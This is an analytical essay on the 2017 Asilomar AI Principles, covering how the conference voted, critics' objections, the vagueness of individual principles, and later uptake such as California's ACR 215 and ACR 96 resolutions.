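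Even under this rule, the last section of the principles included the words "superintelligence" and "existential risks", both of which the 2015 letter had avoided. Sixteen sceptics could have blocked them, so either most of the sceptics who came were willing to accept the words when the recommendation attached to them was mild, or FLI had not invited many sceptics. The people who feared superintelligence could also have used the veto. FLI, MIRI and Bostrom's institute had at least twenty people there in total, so if they all voted, no sentence dismissing the danger could have passed without some of their votes.

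### The borrowed name

The AAAI panel chose Asilomar for its 2009 meeting to recall the biologists' conference of 1975, and FLI's use of the site invited the same comparison. In 1974 a committee under Paul Berg had asked biologists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology. About 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975 to work out how to lift the moratorium. Katja Grace, who studied the 1975 meeting for MIRI and spoke at FLI's workshop in 2017, describes its main product as safety guidelines.

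The biologists sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and set a level of containment for each. The least risky work required lab coats and no eating or smoking at the bench, while the riskiest required airlocks, showers and air pressure low enough to keep organisms from drifting out. They also wanted colleagues to put off a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made the recommendations conditions of its grants.

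A biologist could therefore look up which laboratory an experiment required, and could lose funding for not using it. Developers could not use the 23 principles in this way, because the list did not sort AI systems by danger or specify precautions for each kind. The participants in 2017 had not paused any research either, and Gizmodo noted that developers could violate the principles without consequences. The principle on catastrophic and existential risks calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", which resembles the biologists' aim of matching containment to risk, but the list does not include a scale like the one the biologists supplied.

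The biologists had an easier job in one respect, because they knew which experiments worried them and what accident they feared, an organism escaping from a laboratory. In 2017 Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, told Gizmodo that no existing AI system was going to "go rogue". Detailed containment rules for a superintelligence would have governed experiments that nobody could yet perform. That is a good reason for the lack of rules for superintelligence, but not for the lack of rules for driverless cars or automated parole systems, which engineers were already building.

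The organisers of the 1975 conference also kept to a narrow subject. One of the few non-scientists who took part brought many of the other participants back to Asilomar 25 years later. He recalled in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that they agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers deliberately limited the questions to safety. Even so, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg warned against regulating risks that nobody could measure, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). FLI instead asked its guests to agree on subjects ranging from privacy to superintelligence, so they could say less about each in the few days they had.

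### Who was in the room

According to *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025), the idea that scientists should govern themselves has lasted more than the particular rules from the 1975 Asilomar conference. Blue and Hogan object to that idea and think FLI made it worse. They argue that the people who build a technology and profit from it should not set the terms on which everyone else discusses it. They also accuse FLI of using the conference to promote longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority now) at the expense of people whom existing systems already harm.

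To support the charge of narrowness, Blue and Hogan list critics they call conspicuously absent: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Meredith Whittaker. But Whittaker is on FLI's attendance list and appears in the group photograph with Crawford, who founded the AI Now Institute with her later that year to study the social effects of AI. The other five are not on the list. Blue and Hogan also count Gebru's research institute among the missing, but she did not found it until 2021. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on FLI's list.

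Critics also objected to ideas that many of the guests shared. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised a group of movements they call "TESCREAL", which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Gebru and Torres trace the group to early twentieth-century eugenics. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, their paper finds "significant overlap" between the present-day communities, with Altman and Musk in several of them. Marcin Garbowski's *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) had already described the signers as leading scholars of transhumanism and representatives of high-tech companies.

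The attendance list supports part of this description. Altman, Musk, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and two founders of effective altruism, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, were there, and few computer science conferences would have had so many of them. But the description doesn't fit Goose, Romero, Kahneman or most of the university researchers. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists Romero, the head of the ACLU and an unlikely transhumanist, among the signers. The overlap shows who knew whom, but it doesn't show that a principle about privacy or safety is wrong. The claim about eugenics concerns the history of the ideas, which most of the people voting on the principles may never have considered.

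The 90 per cent rule strengthens the complaint about representation more than the attendance list does. Crawford, Whittaker and Romero could speak in the discussions, but they had three votes, and blocking a principle took 13 if 120 people voted. To add one of their own, they needed the support of nearly everyone else, including the companies they criticised. By choosing whom to invite, FLI determined which minorities were large enough to have power under the rule. Other groups were even smaller. Alexander wrote that the attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that when they discussed how to prevent an AI arms race, they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

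Business was much better represented. Google alone had Larry Page, Schmidt, Norvig, Walker and several people from DeepMind, which it owned. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) describes Altman as an investor in over 1,000 companies. In a 2008 passage that Blue and Hogan quote, Berg warned that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for the approach he had used in 1975. By his standard, AI was probably past that point in 2017. But a meeting without the companies would have produced principles for people who were not building the most capable systems. Aguirre told Gizmodo that FLI wanted a very diverse set of participants but also wanted to ground the work in the developers' knowledge.

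Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technology, took part in the process and is in the group photograph, but he later criticised it. On 1 February 2017, he and Jack Stilgoe, a researcher in science policy, published *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* in *The Guardian*. They called the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that nobody could be against them (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017). Requiring 90 per cent of the vote tends to select for principles that nobody opposes. People outside the conference had no vote on the wording, but they could add their names once the Future of Life Institute had published the list. *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) now has 5,720 signatures.

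## What the 23 principles commit their signers to, and what they leave open

People who added their names online endorsed 23 principles and a short preamble. The preamble predicts that the "continued development" of AI, guided by the principles, "will offer amazing opportunities" for decades and centuries. That prediction doesn't bind the signers, and none of the principles includes a promise that they will do anything themselves. The Future of Life Institute asks visitors only to "demonstrate your support" by signing. People also signed as individuals, so a Google researcher who signed did not commit Google.

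### How the list is arranged

The first five principles, headed "Research Issues", concern the conduct of researchers and investors. Principle 1 gives the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a critique for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) objected that these are not opposites, since something undirected can be useful and something carefully directed can do harm. Rehbein (2018), one of the group, added in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* that an autonomous weapon is certainly useful to the company that makes money from it.

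"Ethics and Values" covers principles 6 to 18, which are mostly about systems that engineers were already building. Principle 8 is the most concrete. If an autonomous system has any part in a judicial decision, it should give "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". A defence lawyer could ask for that explanation, and a judge could find it unsatisfactory. Principle 12, on privacy, gives people control over the data "they generate". Bartosch and colleagues noted that this leaves out the much larger amount that others collect about them. Principle 9 calls designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of advanced systems but does not make them pay for damage.

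The last five principles, "Longer-term Issues", concern machines that nobody had built in 2017. Principle 21 refers to existential risks, principle 22 to recursive self-improvement and principle 23 to superintelligence. The 2015 letter mentioned none of these topics, but it did make a definite recommendation, a programme of research. The last five principles name the dangers but recommend little that anyone could check.

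Nearly all the sentences use "should". Only principles 13 (on liberty), 21 (on catastrophes) and 22 (on self-improving machines) use "must". In 2017, strict requirements on the last two subjects placed no burden on developers.

Dan Weld signed the principles, but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many principles and the lack of any ranking among them. He also remarked that many would apply equally well to pesticides or biotechnology. Most of them would. Risks from pesticides, for example, should also get attention in proportion to their size. Principles 10 and 23 don't apply to pesticides, which have no goals and cannot become more intelligent than people. Principle 22 applies in part, since strict controls on anything that replicates itself would also suit the microbes that worried biologists in 1975.

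### Races, safety, values and weapons

Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." This lets companies race as long as they do not skimp on safety to win. A team that dropped its tests because a rival was about to release a product would clearly break it. Most of the vagueness is in "safety standards", because, as Rehbein pointed out, there were none yet. A team can hardly cut corners on a standard that nobody has written, and teams that write their own standards can decide for themselves what counts as cutting corners.

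It is also difficult to "actively cooperate" when each company can earn more by skipping tests. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $10 billion, and thorough testing takes six months. If both test, they earn $5 billion each. If only one tests, it earns $2 billion, while its rival reaches the market first and earns $7 billion ($8 billion less $1 billion in expected accident costs). If neither tests, they split the market but both pay for accidents, which leaves them $4 billion each. A company therefore earns more by skipping the tests whether its rival tests ($7 billion instead of $5 billion) or not ($4 billion instead of $2 billion), although both earn more if both test than if neither does. Principle 5 recommends this better outcome, but to reach it the companies would need some way to check on each other, and FLI did not propose one.

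Some signers saw this difficulty. The philosopher Susan Schneider called principle 4, which asks for a culture of cooperation and trust, "a nice ideal" that some organisations and governments might not follow, but she still thought it was important to set out the guidelines (Conn, 2017, *Susan Schneider Interview*). Bartosch and colleagues noted that the principles offer no protection to a researcher who shares safety information against an employer's or a government's wishes, and who could lose a job or even go to prison for it.

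Under principle 6, AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", which rules out testing a product at launch and then neglecting it. An outsider could check the further requirement that systems be "verifiably so", but it applies only "where applicable and feasible". The research priorities document explained that safety is hardest to prove for systems that learn and that act in a world their designers only partly know, so this qualifier excuses developers from proof where the public would most want it. Without the qualifier, though, nearly every learning system in use in 2017, including spam filters, would have violated the principle.

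Bartosch and colleagues found the same difficulty in principle 7, which says that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. They argued that some errors will remain inexplicable, because systems like DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo behave in ways that nobody can reconstruct from their algorithms. They therefore wanted stricter rules on control and liability, and state-run archives of the source code and training data. FLI's drafters faced the same technical limit and lowered the requirement instead.

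Under Principle 10, developers should design "highly autonomous" systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values". "Assured" is the strongest verb on the list, and nobody in 2017 could give such an assurance for a highly autonomous system. Taken literally, the principle therefore forbade building one, though few of the company researchers who signed can have read it that way.

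Conn (2017), in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, collected signers' objections. Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" might be too strong and preferred something like "we'll do our best". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wanted to delete "highly", because even a slightly autonomous system should follow human values. Francesca Rossi would also have included systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview*, she said that alignment needed solving "right now" for machines that work with doctors, not because of a future superintelligence.

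Bengio wanted to weaken the promise, while Walsh and Rossi wanted it to cover more systems. The two changes are compatible, since a developer that promises only its best efforts can make that promise for everything it builds. The published version instead sets a strict requirement for a small class of systems, and which systems belong to that class depends on the meaning of "highly". Weld's example of a dangerous machine was Knight Capital's trading software, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He considered it much less intelligent than AlphaGo, which has never hurt anyone. The software traded without asking permission, but it is unclear whether that made it "highly autonomous".

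"Human values" is vaguer still. Stefano Ermon of Stanford told Conn that people from different cultures and backgrounds would disagree about what these values are, and Roman Yampolskiy added that even shared values change over time. Rossi proposed writing down the relevant values for each job. This seems workable for a hospital system, because doctors already have professional standards, but much less so for a system that does thousands of jobs. Principle 11 narrows the phrase a little by listing dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, but these can conflict, for example where a local custom denies women a right.

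Principle 18 states that "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It covers only competition over the weapons, so one country could deploy 100,000 armed autonomous drones and comply, as long as no other country tried to catch up. Weld complained that the principle lacked "any operational form", because a race takes at least two sides and each can blame the other. Walsh thought the race had already begun. According to the Future of Life Institute, he expected armies to use "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

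Rehbein concluded that the signers apparently had nothing against autonomous weapons. This is unfair to many of them, since FLI had published the 2015 letter calling for a ban, and Hassabis and LeCun had signed it. Rehbein's other explanation is better, that under the 90 per cent rule a minority of little more than a tenth could keep a ban off the list. However, nobody has shown that a ban reached the ballot. FLI also kept campaigning on the issue after the conference. Bartosch and colleagues mention that it showed a drastic film about autonomous weapons during United Nations talks in November 2017.

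### A warning in one direction

Under Principle 19, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because there is no consensus. This rules out planning on the assumption that machines will never match people, but not on the assumption that they certainly will by 2030. An even-handed principle would have covered both assumptions.

Signers understood the principle in very different ways. Weld thought it hinted at immediate danger. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that researchers should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that, much as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. That is a very strong assumption, but the principle allows it because it sets no upper limit on capability. Rossi read the principle as being about machines that help people think, and said she saw no upper limit to how much they could help.

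Yampolskiy preferred to err toward preparing too much, because he thought people who did so would still be in good shape. This holds if preparation takes little away from other work, but Weld thought it drew attention from nearer problems. He expected machines to surpass people at many separate tasks, such as driving and radiology, long before one surpassed them at everything, and he wanted more work on getting those machines to explain themselves. Principle 19 gives no date, so the hint about timing that troubled him is not in its wording. He probably read it that way because he had spent the weekend with people who believed it.

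Bartosch and colleagues had the opposite complaint, that principle 19 avoids drawing "red lines". They seem to have confused limits on what machines may turn out to be capable of, which the principle is about, with limits on what people are allowed to build. A government could accept the principle and still forbid people to build such machines. Bartosch and colleagues made a better point when they argued that uncertainty about strong AI is a reason to agree on prohibitions in advance, a proposal the principles don't include.

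Under Principle 20, advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it with "commensurate care and resources". Optimists and pessimists can both agree to this, since "profound change" can mean the end of disease or the end of humanity. Because the wording is "could", so can people who think either outcome is barely possible. The principle sets no minimum amount of money or care, so it excludes only complete indifference. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who signed, thought that profound change would come before AI was "advanced".

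### One in a million and one in ten

Principle 21 says that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Its vagueness is easiest to see with numbers. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. Suppose one signer thinks AI has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, and another puts the chance at one in ten. The number of deaths each expects, on average, is the probability multiplied by the population:

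0.000001 × 7.5 billion = 7,500

0.1 × 7.5 billion = 750 million

The second figure is 100,000 times the first. If both signers are willing to spend $1,000 per expected death, the first would spend $7.5 million and the second $750 billion. The smaller sum is close to what FLI gave out in its first round of grants, so the first signer could say that the world had already spent enough. The larger sum is more than the United States spent on its military in 2017. Both signers comply with principle 21, and neither could use it to show that the other was doing too little or too much.

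They might also disagree about what counts as an impact. Suppose the first signer also cares about people who would otherwise live in the future, and expects 100,000 of them for each person alive today. A one in a million chance of losing them all then comes to 750 million expected deaths, the same as the second signer's figure, even though the first signer's estimate of the danger has not changed. Longtermists count future people this way, but many other people do not.

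Principle 21 also leaves out whether the efforts would work, because it ties effort to the size of the risk alone. In the home insurance argument, the case for research depended on r, the share of the danger that research done now would remove. If r is close to zero, the second signer's $750 billion would remove almost none of the danger, but under principle 21 the signer should still spend it.

Bartosch and colleagues observed that "efforts" are not the same as success. A developer could try as hard as the risk warranted, fail, and still have complied. A rule cannot guarantee that precautions will work, but it can forbid a developer to go ahead when they have failed.

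Weld asked how he could disagree with the principle, but it made him uneasy because he thought it implied that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk. It doesn't imply this, because someone who puts the probability at zero owes zero effort under the principle and can sign without inconsistency. The signers did agree, however, that existential risk belonged on a list of serious concerns about AI, which was a gain for people who had spent years trying to get researchers to discuss it.

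### Self-improvement and superintelligence

Under principle 22, systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to rapid growth must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". This rules out starting such a system without precautions, but presupposes that somebody may start one. Bartosch and colleagues thought the wording suited its subject better than that of principle 21, but noted that a complete ban is never mentioned. They admitted that someone would probably ignore a ban to gain an advantage.

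"Strict" is obviously vague, but "designed to" may matter more. A system that began to improve itself without anyone planning it would fall outside the principle. So, perhaps, would an AI that helps a company's engineers build its successor, because people would still be taking part in each round. The narrow definition also helps to explain why sceptics accepted a principle about the intelligence explosion, since anyone who thinks that nobody will ever build such a machine gives up nothing by demanding strict controls on it.

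Principle 23, "Common Good", says that people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom had proposed a "common good principle" in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the same two conditions and identical wording about ethical ideals, and FLI's drafters almost certainly took the principle from him. They added that the benefit should not go to "one state or organization", which makes it clearer that the principle excludes projects such as a government's attempt to dominate other countries.

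Bostrom had also given an example of how a company might comply. It could keep its ordinary profits but promise to give humanity as a whole anything above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. FLI's drafters did not include this or any other test, so a company can always claim that its product will benefit everyone.

Bartosch and colleagues asked which ideals were meant. Getting rich and obeying religious law to the letter are both widely shared ideals. More than a billion people, they wrote, support a woman's right to an abortion, and more than a billion support the protection of unborn life from conception. A superintelligence could not fully serve both groups. They also asked why anyone should want to create a superintelligence, which the principle does not address because it starts with the purpose a superintelligence should serve.

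### What stricter versions would have said

The wording in the right-hand column of this table is invented. The numbers are arbitrary, and some of the rules might be unwise. The examples show what the principles would have needed for an outsider to tell whether someone had broken them.

| Principle | Vaguest words | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Race avoidance | "safety standards" | Developers will agree on written tests by 2019 and let rivals' inspectors watch them |
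| 6. Safety | "where applicable and feasible" | Nobody may use an AI system in a hospital or vehicle until an independent laboratory has verified it |
| 10. Value alignment | "highly", "human values" | Developers must publish the values each system follows and switch off any system that departs from them |
| 18. Arms race | "arms race" | No state may build weapons that choose and attack people without human control |
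| 19. Capability caution | "strong assumptions" | Plans must cover both an AI that far surpasses people within 20 years and one that never does |
| 20. Importance | "commensurate" | Every AI company will spend a fifth of its research budget on safety |
| 21. Risks | "expected impact" | Nobody may run a system if an independent panel puts its chance of causing a global catastrophe above one in a million |
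| 22. Self-improvement | "designed to", "strict" | Nobody may let a system redesign itself until outside inspectors confirm that people can stop it |
| 23. Common good | "widely shared ethical ideals" | Nobody may build a superintelligence before a treaty settles who controls it and who gets the proceeds |

Most of the stricter versions specify who has to act, and several add a deadline, an inspector or a condition for stopping. The 23 principles contain no timetable, regulator or penalty, and no condition under which a developer has to stop. They rarely specify whose duty something is. Only four sentences have people with a duty as their subject: "teams developing AI systems" in principle 5, "designers and builders" in principle 9, "humans" in principle 16 and "we" in principle 19. None of them identifies a particular company, government or office.

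Vague words can work in a rule if someone has the authority to interpret and enforce it. Under principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty, and Rehbein was alarmed that this allows reasonable curtailment. Ordinary law also allows some limits on liberty and often uses words like "reasonable", but judges decide what those words mean in each case and can order people to comply. Rehbein made nearly the same point when he wrote that in a democracy only the courts may restrict such rights. The Asilomar principles use similar language but have no court, so in practice each developer interprets them for itself.

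FLI has since published texts much closer to the right-hand column. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. The first text specifies an actor, a duration and a threshold, and the second specifies conditions for lifting the prohibition. FLI could evidently be this specific when it did not need nine tenths of conference attendees to approve the wording.

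### What the critics wanted instead

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher whom FLI had invited to San Juan but not to Asilomar, refused to sign. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, argued that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow, because one applies after a system has done harm and the other in court. He expected advanced AI to influence people too subtly for them to notice, for instance through talking machines that keep them company and nudge their political opinions. He thought people could learn of this only if developers had to disclose what every advanced system was for and how it worked.

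The usual objection to disclosure is that it helps criminals and competitors. Bartosch and colleagues, who also wanted more openness, called this a dilemma, because publishing an algorithm makes it easier to misuse. Hibbard answered that Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, so respectable companies need watching too. He also thought that governments could detect secret projects by the electricity and computing power they used. His case is stronger for disclosing what a system is meant to do than how it works, since a company could reveal that its chatbot tries to sell things without publishing any code.

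Hibbard thought that he or his colleagues could have argued for a strong transparency principle if FLI had invited them. They might have persuaded some people, but the companies at Asilomar had trade secrets to protect and probably enough votes to block it. Principles 14 and 15 say that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that everyone should share in the prosperity. Hibbard noticed that bare subsistence payments to people who had lost their jobs might satisfy both, while the owners of the machines became enormously rich.

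Rehbein and his co-authors wanted to reverse the burden of proof. At Asilomar, a restriction on AI needed 90 per cent support. They argued that, under the European Union's precautionary principle, a technology should instead need 90 per cent support to go ahead. That rule would let a tenth of the population block a medical scanner as easily as a weapon. The comparison with Asilomar is also loose, because the vote there decided which principles went on a list and did not license any technology. Their argument is most convincing for machines that might do irreversible harm, where a mistaken permission is much worse than a mistaken delay.

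Garbowski objected that the principles never define "beneficial" or "common good" or name a system of values. He wanted definitions first, then a consistent ethics, then laws with effective supervision, and finally independent bodies to assess the results. He conceded that a unified standard might be impossible, because people start from different ideas of what a human being is. If so, his order of work would postpone the laws indefinitely, even though people who disagree about human nature have agreed on rules for medicines and aircraft.

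In his book *Critique of the Asilomar AI Principles*, Gábor Olivér (2022) describes the principles as an attempt to limit AI development for the sake of Homo sapiens. He expects them to gain time at most, because technology tends towards greater autonomy, and he thinks humans will also have to adapt their own evolution. Extra time would be useful if researchers used it to solve the technical problems, but it is hard to see how the principles would provide any, since they set no limit on development and their preamble presents further development as desirable.

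### Was the vagueness deliberate?

No organiser seems to have said publicly that FLI chose vague words to win signatures. The closest is a remark by Ariel Conn, who wrote for FLI and interviewed the signers. Two weeks after FLI announced the principles, Conn wrote that they "will mean different things to different people". She gave this as a reason to discuss each principle separately, and called the list the beginning of a conversation. Her remark shows that FLI knew about the vagueness and did not mind admitting it, but not that anyone had planned it.

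FLI's later behaviour fits her account. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* links to 15 interviews, several of which criticise the wording, and invites readers to disagree politely. FLI would be unlikely to have published these interviews if it wanted to conceal the differences among its signers.

The drafting process is better evidence, because anyone who sets a 90 per cent agreement threshold can foresee that it will favour sentences with several possible meanings. FLI's organisers accepted vagueness to get agreement, which is not quite the same as wanting the principles to be vague.

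The evidence is strongest for principle 18, because FLI had published a demand for a ban 18 months earlier and the organisers therefore knew what a stricter sentence looked like. It is also fairly strong for principle 23, because Bostrom had described the wording FLI borrowed as vague. He thought it could serve as a starting point until people made it into specific requirements that others could verify. Anyone who took the sentence from his book could have read this warning beside it, although Bostrom was not speaking for FLI.

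Somebody must have added the qualification "where applicable and feasible" to principle 6 on purpose, perhaps for accuracy, since nobody could verify most systems. For other phrases, the text is the only evidence of intent. FLI's drafters may have written "designed to" in principle 22 to exclude accidental self-improvement, or they may never have considered that case. They may have made principle 19 one-sided because they worried about superintelligence, or because the overconfident people they had in mind were all sceptics. Critics who treat every gap in the list as a deliberate tactic are claiming more than anyone has shown.

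### Two theories of vague agreement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of agreements that leave things out. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species for its beauty and another because God made it, but both can support the same law. Neither has to prove the other's deepest beliefs wrong, and the losing side in any later dispute loses less. People can also change their minds without abandoning the agreement.

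The 2015 letter fits this description well. Its signers agreed on a particular course, more research on making AI do what people want, and left out their conflicting reasons. With most of the 23 principles, signers accepted a general statement but disagreed about what it requires. Sunstein recognised this kind of agreement too. People who all believe in free speech may be bitterly divided over hate speech, and a constitution can still usefully guarantee free speech. Courts work out what a constitution's general phrases mean, case by case, but FLI gave nobody that task for its principles.

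In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that speakers do not always need to be clear. An ambiguous goal lets members of an organisation keep their different views and still feel part of a common effort, which he called "unified diversity". It also makes it easier to adapt, because people can reinterpret the goal as circumstances change. The Asilomar participants needed both, since Weld and Yampolskiy could not have worked out a joint position on superintelligence in a weekend. But they could both sign principle 19, and afterwards each could explain in public what he thought it meant.

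Eisenberg also saw that ambiguity protects powerful people, because they can deny whichever interpretation becomes inconvenient. This is the main argument against the wording of the principles. A company accused of breaking principle 21 could reply that it had always considered the expected impact small. Under principle 5 it could point to its own safety standards, and under principle 23 to its mission statement. An outside critic could cite the same wording but would have no access to the company's estimates or test results, and no body to hear the complaint.

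Supporters can answer that the alternative in 2017 was a shorter list or none, rather than a strict one, because a few company researchers could have voted down every entry in the right-hand column. This defends the long-term principles better than those on systems already in use. Even a conference that could not agree on any standard might have agreed on who should write one, and by when.

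## How the principles were used and tested after 2017

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a Republican in California's State Assembly, introduced a resolution endorsing all 23 Asilomar principles. When he made the case for them to Techwire, a news site about technology in state government, he mainly cited their supporters, saying that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. The resolution, ACR 215, had 73 sponsors. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), it passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against it.

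### What California endorsed

The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), or ACR 215, expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but assigns no tasks to agencies or duties to developers. It is a concurrent resolution, which states the opinion of the two houses but does not make law, and the governor neither signs nor vetoes it. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls it "legislation" but acknowledges later in the text that the principles set no enforceable rules. The four hearings shown in CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) took 62 minutes altogether.

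Josh Hoover, another Assembly Republican, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 14 August as part of a consent calendar, a list of measures expected to pass without debate. The Senate referred the resolution to its Judiciary Committee nine days later, and it got no further. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, wrongly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. That was the last day of the legislative session, when unfinished measures die, so the resolution's expiry was probably recorded as its adoption.

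The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the analysis that members received before voting on ACR 96, reveals more than the vote does. It mentions a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed that May, and says that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. Yet principle 21, which the analysis reprints in full, names existential risks. The analyst either overlooked the phrase or thought that a passing mention did not count. The analysis also credits the principles with putting people's wellbeing above corporate profits, though none of them mentions profits. Hoover's statement lists "fairness" among the principles, although none of the 23 requires AI systems to be fair.

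The resolution also gave many of the signatories a higher status than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does. It credited the principles to 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 "leaders in government, industry, and academia". FLI calls the second group "others", and anyone can join it by filling in a form. The two numbers add up to 5,720, the total still shown on FLI's page, so either hardly anyone has signed since June 2023 or FLI has stopped updating the count.

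No organisation registered support for ACR 96 or opposition to it. Companies had no reason to lobby against the resolution because it required nothing of them. The same analysis lists four AI bills that would have imposed duties. Two had stalled in committee and a third had been postponed for a year. The fourth, which required the state to inventory its own high-risk automated systems, became law that October. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

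Vermont's legislature set up offices to do the work. A task force studied AI from 2018 to 2020, and VPIRG's *AI Bill moves to VT Senate* reports that the state's House then unanimously passed a bill to create a permanent commission. The law that followed in 2022 established a Division and a Council on Artificial Intelligence within the state's technology agency, according to *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview* by Combs and Raiche (2025), two of the officials in charge. Vermont soon had a code of ethics and an inventory of the state's AI systems. The code may be no more precise than the Asilomar principles, but Vermont has officials whose job is to interpret it.

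OpenAI published its charter in the same month that Kiley introduced ACR 215, and some of the language is close to FLI's. OpenAI's mission is for artificial general intelligence to benefit "all of humanity", the phrase in principles 15 and 23, and OpenAI promises in the charter not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power". Its founders had used similar words since 2015, so the resemblance does not prove that OpenAI borrowed from FLI. The charter was much more definite about racing than principle 5. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was.

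### Did later documents follow Asilomar?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made large claims for the Asilomar principles. In 2018 it called them "the most widely adopted effort of their kind". In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), it told the United Nations that they were among the earliest tools of AI governance, and it now describes them as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts". Three comparative studies can be used to check these claims.

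In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) found 47 principles in six documents they considered authoritative, including the Asilomar principles, and reduced the 47 to five. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. They called the fifth "explicability", meaning that people should be able to find out how a system works and who is answerable for it. They noted that FLI's list was unusually specific about arms races, self-improving AI and the unknown limits of future systems, and placed all three under avoiding harm.

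Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined a much larger collection of 84 sets of guidelines, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016, and sorted the contents under eleven values. Transparency was the most common, in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. No value appeared in all 84. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and none came from a country in Africa or South America.

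*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents and found eight recurring themes, with fairness and non-discrimination in every one. Fjeld said in an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center that such documents were "coming out hot and heavy" when the team started, and that the agreement on general themes was a main finding.

All three samples include the Asilomar principles, so researchers plainly considered them worth reading. Their influence on later documents is harder to establish, because FLI compiled its list from earlier reports that later drafters could also read. A document may therefore resemble the Asilomar list because both drew on the same sources.

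Superintelligence and self-improvement, two unusual subjects in FLI's list, are not among the terms that Jobin and colleagues grouped under their eleven values. This is only moderately good evidence that later drafters ignored these subjects, because the researchers sorted documents by ethical value and would have put a warning about superintelligence under avoiding harm. The terms do include "non-subversion", the title of principle 17, but that may mean only that the researchers had read FLI's list.

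The evidence on fairness is clearer. By 2019 fairness was the second most common subject, and much of the public argument was about software that treated people worse because of their race or sex. The 23 principles do not mention bias or discrimination. The closest they come is principle 15, on sharing wealth, which Jobin and colleagues would have counted under justice. Later drafters must have taken their concern with discrimination from somewhere else.

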